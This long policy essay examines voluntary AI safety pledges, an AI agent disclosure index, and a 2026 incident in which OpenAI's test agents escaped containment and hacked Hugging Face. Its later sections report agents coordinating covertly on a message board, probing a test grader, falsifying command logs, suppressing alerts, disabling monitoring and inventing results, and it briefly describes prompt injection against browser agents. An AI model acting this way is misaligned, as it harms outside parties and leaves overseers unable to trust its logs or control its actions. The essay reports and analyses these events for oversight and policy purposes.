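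A related weakness of the safety frameworks is that each company can rewrite its own. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI was open about the revision, and the argument for it is sensible. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one company's restraint may protect nobody. But this rule makes a careful company's safeguards depend partly on what the least careful one does. Separate voluntary promises cannot easily solve that problem, because a company that makes no promise or breaks one can still trigger the exception.

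### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House and published a one-off agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", after Trump's preferred term for AI. News reports also call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

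The companies agreed to four layers of control, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
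- **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company brings in an independent organisation to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports.

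The promise about hacking reflects how much AI had changed since 2023. The earlier commitments asked companies to test for autonomous behaviour, but mostly as a capability that a future model might have. By the time of the accord, an OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. It also reports that the signatories already followed several of the accord's practices, so they were partly promising to continue what they were doing.

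The audit is the largest advance on the 2023 pledges, which included testing by outside experts but gave nobody the job of checking whether a company's safeguards worked. The phrase "operating as intended" limits what the auditor can achieve, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to review one in every hundred sessions in which an agent works unsupervised. An auditor who finds that it does so can confirm that it operates as intended, even if one in a hundred is far too few. A good auditor would point this out, but the company could treat the comment as outside the scope of the audit.

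In 2023 the companies promised to tell the public about their systems, but nobody was required to check what they said. In 2026 they promised audits, but the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and accounts of the four layers mention no duty to publish them or give them to a regulator.

Even so, the audits could make voluntary disclosure work better. If all six companies keep their pledges, everyone will know that each has an audit report, so a company that withholds its report can no longer be mistaken for one that has nothing to disclose. This would work only if the reports covered roughly the same topics, but each company agrees on the scope with its own auditor.

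Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. Trump expected companies to comply partly to protect their reputations, saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He expected the companies to police each other. He also planned to name an overseer and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

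Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies for cases where someone uses AI to do harm. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues businesses for deceiving consumers. The FTC is relevant because a public promise can have some legal force even when it carries no penalty of its own. A company that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one might face a deception case. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge this way because nobody has defined the word.

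The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive.

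### The defence of pledges

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a pledge. Companies can agree on one within two months, and few legislatures could pass an AI law that quickly. In a British example from December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed ten principles for responsible development, known as the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations had begun only two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

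Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues, whose scores critics often cite, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. The same pledge can also apply in several countries with different legal systems. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the freedom to innovate also helps companies improve safety.

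Another argument for pledges is that they give lawmakers a trial run. Several people made this point to Transformer about the 2023 commitments, and safety frameworks are a good example. Companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks and developed them in different ways, which gave legislators something to examine. California's SB 53 later made such a document compulsory for large developers. Legislators would have found the bill harder to draft if no company had ever written a framework.

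Critics mostly accept that pledges are a useful beginning. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called the 2023 pledges "a valuable first step" that must lead to binding rules, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A year later, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was harsher about the 2026 accord, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

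The trial-run argument also implies that someone should learn from the trial. Wang and colleagues drew three lessons from the 2023 pledges: future commitments should be precise, should suit the companies that make them, and should let the public verify the results. They suggested, for instance, that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each promise. The accord improved on the 2023 text by adding an auditor, but it did little to make the promises more precise, and the public still has no assured way to see the results. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same promises as companies whose main business is training models.

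A pledge may also delay the law it was meant to prepare for. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. Both outcomes are now visible, since California has turned one promise into law while Congress remains at an impasse. That impasse has many other causes, so it would be too strong to blame the pledges for it, but they do make it easier for politicians to argue that something is already in place. Wang and colleagues warn that signing a pledge can create the illusion of significant action when a company does not follow through.

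None of this shows that a law would have produced better behaviour than the pledges did. Wang and colleagues note that there is little evidence on either approach because most of the policies are recent. Their study found large gaps in what companies disclosed under voluntary commitments, but it did not compare them with similar companies under a legal duty.

### A standards body for the industry

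The industry testing body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would address one weakness of the pledges: each company decides for itself what counts as adequate testing. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerages that deal with the American public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules and can review its penalties. This arrangement has some of the speed and expertise of self-regulation, but firms can't simply leave. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have similar expertise but lack most of FINRA's power over its members.

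Elon Musk suggested a looser arrangement that September, in which the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look hard for them. But they may also exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or go easy on each other because their own models will be tested too. Companies would also have to give their competitors early access to valuable models.

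Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without agreed ways of measuring safety, a way to report failed tests to the right people, a requirement that the company fix the problem, and clear responsibility for each step. Otherwise, Bogen warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". The hardest case for any outside testing body would be a model that fails a test a week before its launch, when the company disputes the result and a rival is about to release something similar. A voluntary body could publish its objection if its members had agreed to that in advance, but to stop the release it would need authority that the companies could not withdraw.

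## What makers of AI agents publish: the 2025 AI Agent Index

The White House pledges mainly concern companies that train AI models, but many companies sell agents built on someone else's model. HubSpot, Perplexity and Zapier, for example, sell agents but signed neither pledge. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents for 30 widely used agents to find out what such companies disclose.

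### Choosing and checking the agents

The researchers first asked AI research tools to list significant agents and got 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, make changes on a computer, and cope with vague instructions. It also needed a large audience, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI. Finally, the public had to be able to use it off the shelf for general tasks. This rule excluded agents that companies run only in-house, which outsiders know even less about.

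The final list had 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. The fields included where the developer is legally based, the agent's tools, the approvals it asks for and its safety tests. Each author took a set of fields and completed it for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. They settled disagreements over 37 entries by discussion. The team also used GPT-5.2 to search for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

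On December 12, 2025, the team sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by January 11. Only 23% responded, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The holidays may have lowered the response rate, but companies could still submit corrections after the deadline.

### What was missing

Eight of the index's 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across all the agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. By subtraction, only 92 of the other 1,110 entries were blank, or 8%. The companies were therefore fairly open about their products in general, but much less open about safety.

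The 56% figure needs a small correction because one of the eight fields is for known incidents, and a blank there may mean there were none to report. Eight agents had a known incident or reported security concern, so up to 22 of the blanks could have this explanation. Without that field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries (54%) would still be blank.

Developers published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information about outside testing for 23. Scores on capability benchmarks had been published for nine agents.

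According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the agents showed "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these. The four were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues list the same four as having agent-specific system cards, but elsewhere in the paper they list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini. They may have counted cards differently in the two places, since Claude Code's safety evaluation is a section in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

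### One agent, field by field

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. It advertises Comet for "everything that can be delegated", including email, groceries and personal finances. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry shows what a careful outsider could learn about the product at the end of 2025.

A Comet customer could identify the company, read its terms of service and see that it claimed to meet standards for data security and card payments. They could also watch each step the agent took and stop it at any time. But the researchers were "unsure" which model Comet used, and found few details about its memory and no safety framework. They could not decide between autonomy levels 4 and 5 because they never saw the agent ask for approval. Before giving Comet access to a bank account, a customer would want to know whether it ever asks for approval.

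The owner of a website that Comet visits could learn even less. Browsers send each site a short label called a user-agent string, but the researchers found no published label for Comet. Outsiders report that it uses the same label as Chrome, and its requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. A shop would therefore struggle to tell whether a customer or the customer's agent placed an order, and could not easily count the agent's mistakes or block it.

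Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", so a site's rules for automated crawlers should not apply to them. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Perplexity's agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Agents already have a technical way to identify themselves. ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request, which a website can verify, but none of the other 29 agents in the index did this.

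The safety fields are easier to interpret when compared with those for Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight fields. Prompt injection, one of the risks in the table, is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page.

| Safety field | Comet | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Defences against prompt injection | Permission needed to edit files or run commands; filters for hostile text |
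| Isolation from other systems | None found | Limits on file and network access |
| Risks tested | Prompt injection | Misuse of agents, in the model's system card |
| Developer's safety results | None found | In the same card |
| Outside testing | None found | A test of tool use, in the same card |
| Capability benchmarks | None found | In the same card |
| Program for reporting flaws | Yes | Yes |
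| Known incidents | Prompt injection; a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer | An AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign |

Half of the safety fields for Comet, Perplexity's browser, are blank in the 2025 AI Agent Index. A customer could learn that Perplexity takes prompt injection seriously and has published research on preventing it, but not how often such attacks still succeed against Comet. Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported one of Comet's known weaknesses.

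### A model's system card and the agent built on it

Four of Claude Code's entries rely on a system card for the underlying model. This works well enough because Anthropic makes both the model and the agent. But most agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the company that builds the agent is often not the one that developed the model.

HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI tests the model and writes its system card. HubSpot then adds tools, a protective filter and access to business data. The customer writes the instructions, sets permissions and decides which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent triggered by a change to a record can run in the background without it. OpenAI cannot test the model in advance for all these choices, and the customer has no way to inspect it.

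The added parts affect how much harm a model's errors can do. Suppose a model obeys the hidden instructions in one of every 200 hostile emails. In a chatbot that only summarises email, the result is a bad summary that the reader may notice. In an agent that can also send email, the same error could send a customer list to a stranger. If the agent must ask before it emails anyone outside the company, a careful employee can prevent this. The rate listed in the model's system card would be the same in all three cases.

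Customers may not know which card to read. Nine of the agents let users choose among models from several providers, and it was unclear which model Comet used.

A card for the whole agent can cover much more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists seven areas of testing, including cyber capabilities and autonomy, while its Comet entry lists only prompt injection. OpenAI could test the model and the software around it together because it controlled both. HubSpot could test a typical Breeze agent, but not every agent its customers might build.

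Model cards still help people who buy agents, because a model that is easily fooled by hidden instructions will cause trouble in any product that uses it. Staufer and colleagues also point out that when most agents depend on a few model families, evaluators can concentrate on those families. But a buyer who reads only the model's card may be falsely reassured about the agent.

### Whether silence means danger

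A University of Cambridge announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, called safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". The index supports "lagging" better than "dangerously", because the researchers ran no safety tests. They wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist.

The incident records do not settle the question either. Claude Code had the most safety information and a known incident. Manus, a chat agent, also had a known incident but was tied for the least information, with only one safety field filled, presumably the one for the incident itself. Security researchers tend to examine popular products, so an agent with no known incidents may simply have attracted less attention.

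Some of the least documented agents may have less opportunity to do harm. Enterprise platforms had the highest share of blank safety fields, but a Breeze agent, for example, works mainly with a company's own databases and tools, which limits its effect on outsiders. Large business customers may also see test reports that the public cannot. Only one of the five agents from Chinese companies had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may have undisclosed safety practices.

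The theory of voluntary disclosure does, however, give buyers some reason to be suspicious of silence. A company may also be silent because it never ran the tests, and that would still matter to a customer who needs to know how the agent behaves. A blank field is therefore better evidence that the company did little testing than that its agent is unsafe.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". The empty fields in the index support the first conclusion. The second is harder to establish because the index, like the scoring of the White House pledges, has no comparison group of companies legally required to disclose.

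### Whether disclosure falls as autonomy rises

The three kinds of agents differ in both autonomy and disclosure.

| Kind of agent | Usual autonomy levels | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (12) | 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser (5) | 4–5 | 60% |
| Enterprise (13) | 1–2 during design, 3–5 once deployed | 66% |

These figures are weak evidence that companies disclose less about more autonomous agents, because the browser figure rests on only five products. If all eight fields had been filled in for one browser agent with an average number of blanks, that figure would have dropped from 60% to 48%, close to the figure for chat agents. The categories are also a rough guide to autonomy. The index classes Claude Code as a chat agent, for example, but users can let it work at level 4.

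A different measure gives the opposite result. All four agents with their own published safety evaluations were among the 13 most autonomous. If the four had been drawn at random from the 30 agents, all of them would have fallen in that group only about 2.6% of the time. But the four agents come from three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and counting each company once raises the probability to about 7%.

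How much is published about an agent's safety probably depends more on who developed it than on how autonomous it is. Large AI companies build some of the most autonomous agents and also have staff who write system cards. Perplexity built an agent at least as autonomous as theirs and published much less about its safety. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare several agents from the same company, and the index includes too few agents per company for that.

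### The developers of the underlying models

Researchers have longer-running data on the companies that train the underlying models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of these developers on 100 indicators, covering topics from training data to monitoring after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

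That fall exaggerates the change in the companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised all but nine of the indicators and made some harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both years' indexes averaged about 49 in 2025, so excluding the newcomers roughly halves the fall.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. For companies that declined, such as Anthropic and Mistral, the index's researchers had to find the information themselves and may have missed some of it.

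There is no comparable trend for AI agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety, but it covered 67 agents under different criteria.

Model developers show a similar gap. Twelve of the 13 developers published capability evaluations, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their model. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to marketing and the risk of lawsuits.

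Companies that sell to businesses took the top three places in the model index, led by IBM with 95 points out of 100, yet enterprise agents had the most blank safety fields in the agent index. One reason for the difference is that the indices cover different things. A business customer may ask a developer about pirated training data but not about how an agent treats the websites it visits. Many enterprise platforms also come from companies that are not in the model index because they train no major model of their own. IBM itself was less open about its agent, watsonx Orchestrate, than about its model. The agent is one of four in the agent index with no documented way to stop it.

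Asking companies directly can still produce new disclosures. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House pledges, the companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the 2025 model index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft of their models, partly because the researchers had asked. The two studies cover different companies, so the improvement is hard to measure. Wan and colleagues expect disclosure about training data to increase next, because European law now requires model developers to publish a summary of that data, with penalties from August 2026.

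## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The AI Agent Index excluded agents that companies run only in-house. In July 2026, agents of this kind left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

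Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model, so the public would not normally have learned about this one. Outsiders could learn what it had done only from OpenAI or from whoever it harmed. The victim disclosed the incident before OpenAI did.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

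| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and notices forbidden internet access | That team |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to a hacking test whose agents are using a message board; they advise that the test need not stop | On-call staff |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that an internal software service is compromised and take it offline | Security leaders, who do not know about the message board |
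| July 7 | The hacking tests resume | |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents they are |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | OpenAI, which does not yet see the link to Hugging Face |
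| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

By July 16, Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous agents but stated that the company did not know which model they ran on. Hugging Face suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models. The public learned this only when OpenAI came forward, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts.

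OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

### Not knowing and not telling

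OpenAI took public responsibility ten days after the intrusion began. For the first nine days it did not know that its agents were involved, so a law requiring it to disclose this as soon as it knew would have brought the announcement forward by at most a day. Hugging Face had good reason to warn its users, but it still took three days after the intrusion ended to announce it.

The nine days are harder to excuse, because some employees already knew part of what had happened. The intrusion began about 46 days after the late-May observation, 14 days after the June alert and six days after the July 5 alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. Yet the staff who answered the June alert had connected the suspicious activity to a message board, and that information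 had not reached the people who decided whether to resume the tests.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

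The one-day figure leaves out a longer delay. OpenAI told no one outside the company about the agents' behaviour after the May observation or the first two alerts. On July 6, the day after finding the damage, it told JFrog about a flaw in the compromised software, which JFrog makes. Security teams have a well-established custom of privately warning suppliers about flaws, but they had no similar custom for warning others that a company's own agents had found and used one.

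OpenAI's first public statement, on July 21, did not mention the two alerts that came before the one on July 19. It said that the company's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026), which was true of the July 19 alert. The company described the findings as preliminary, and whoever wrote the statement may not have known about the earlier alerts.

OpenAI also revised its statement as it learned more. On July 28, it clarified that the model it had called "pre-release" was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

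The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the technical report, counted at least a week between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible. The technical report later made it possible to count from the late-May observation, which gives a gap of about eight weeks. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing facts that made it look slower, but outsiders could not correct the figure until it did.

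A duty to report near misses might have helped more than a duty to announce completed attacks. If companies had been required to tell a regulator about any serious escape from a test environment within 15 days, a report on the late-May observation would have been due around June 10, a month before the intrusion. A report on the July 5 compromise would have been due on July 20, the day OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face anyway. The rule would therefore have helped only if someone had recognised the May events as serious, which OpenAI failed to do under its own process.

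OpenAI's later investigation found that its agents had already used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, in work unrelated to the July tests. A warning that month might therefore have been quite specific, and Hugging Face could have looked for similar activity. However, it is unclear how much of the account use had been seen by the team that noticed the forbidden internet access.

### Three investigators and six days

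OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. It invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found and the terms under which they worked.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they cooperated and whether they tried to hide their actions. The questions did not cover OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings, its safeguards or its plans for preventing another incident.

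The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing again under slightly different conditions.

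The investigators had much better access to records. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a larger set. In total, they received about 1,300.

To check for missing transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This tested for selective disclosure, but OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board.

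The three investigators had too much text to read themselves. To finish in six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and took no other payment. GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators spot-checked what they could.

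GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for reading the material because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about and sometimes described their behaviour too charitably. It also made ordinary mistakes, once leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. However, they say they could not have covered so much material in the time available without it.

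OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. According to the front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions noted in the report.

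That statement helps readers judge whether an omission is harmless. If OpenAI had insisted on quietly removing something important, the investigators could have changed the statement to alert readers. But the statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not what it never showed the investigators.

The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgment during drafting and editing. They still stand by their conclusions. A public accident investigator would have less reason to worry about this, because a company could not decline the next investigation.

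### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's report and the outside report came out on the same day. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest revelation in the outside report was the number of agents involved. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

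The report also clarified each model's role. In its first statement, OpenAI had attributed the attack to a combination of models, naming GPT-5.6 Sol before the unreleased one. Wijk and colleagues found that the unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents. Someone who read only the first statement might reasonably have worried more about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The two accounts also differ on motive. In July, OpenAI said the agents broke in to steal answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. By August, OpenAI acknowledged that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answer, although it still listed looking up solutions as a main cause. Hiding the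 answers better would not stop agents that are trying to learn how a scorer works.

The most important disagreement is about the records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. The agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more skilful falsification.

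The two accounts may refer to different logs, and both may be true. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Readers have to reconcile the accounts without the underlying data, and the answer affects how far anyone can trust an agent's activity log.

The outside report also cannot confirm who at OpenAI knew what before the attack, the most sensitive part of the timeline. Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion, but the investigators did not examine the late-May observation or the decisions after the June and July alerts, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

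### What METR wants next time, and Anthropic's incidents

In late July, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log them systematically and to let independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The proposal is a useful standard for judging what OpenAI provided.

| What METR wants investigators to be able to do | What OpenAI provided |
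|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since training was outside the agreed questions |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker, narrower one to establish the basic facts. OpenAI provided something close to the narrower version. In its own report, OpenAI went further into the causes and found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had grown worse during training. No outsider has published a check of that analysis.

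Anthropic has reported similar cases, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account as relayed by The Decoder. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their test environments, while others invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR non-public information for the report.

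These disclosures support OpenAI's argument that the problem is not unique to it, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. A developer that searches its logs carefully and reports every escape will appear to have more incidents than one that barely looks. Anthropic's reports show that its agents sometimes escaped and that Anthropic noticed and was willing to say so. Readers cannot tell from them whether its agents escaped more or less often than OpenAI's, because the companies have no common definition of an incident and no outsider has counted their incidents using the same method.

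Hugging Face was also an unusual victim because it had its own logs, skilled security staff and a reason to tell its users. When an escaped agent stays inside its developer's network, no outside victim can investigate or disclose the incident, so the public depends on the developer alone to report it.

### The states ask for more

State officials soon began demanding information. On August 3, a coalition of 15 states accused OpenAI of a complete lack of oversight and transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that Alabama then subpoenaed the company for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it would give its technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings.

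Alabama's request concerned who inside the company had foreseen trouble, which the outside investigators had no mandate to ask. The request could also make employees hesitate to put concerns in writing if they expect their names to end up in a state's files.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and deceived the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the same figure as the number of times agents escaped containment.

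The figure of 80 escapes is hard to interpret without a definition of what was counted. In July, OpenAI had said it knew of no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. That could be true even if agents had escaped 80 times, provided the other escapes were minor. Without a list of the incidents, the public cannot tell whether the 80 were mostly trivial or included several near misses.

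In the complaint, Bonta alleges that California could not get such a list either, because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

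Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled, but an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

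The case may also discourage other companies with similar problems from disclosing them. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's early October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI volunteered that information, and a state is now using it in court. If the rest of the allegations are true, however, OpenAI was already withholding the less flattering details while publishing its reports.

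### Did voluntary disclosure work?

The case that voluntary disclosure worked here is stronger than critics sometimes allow. OpenAI announced that it was responsible a day after finding out. Five weeks later it published a long, dated account that included warnings it had missed, and it let outsiders publish a separate report that disagreed with its early explanation. It also revealed events from May that no outsider seems to have known about. Little of this was legally required, because California's duty to report safety incidents covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and so appears not to have applied.

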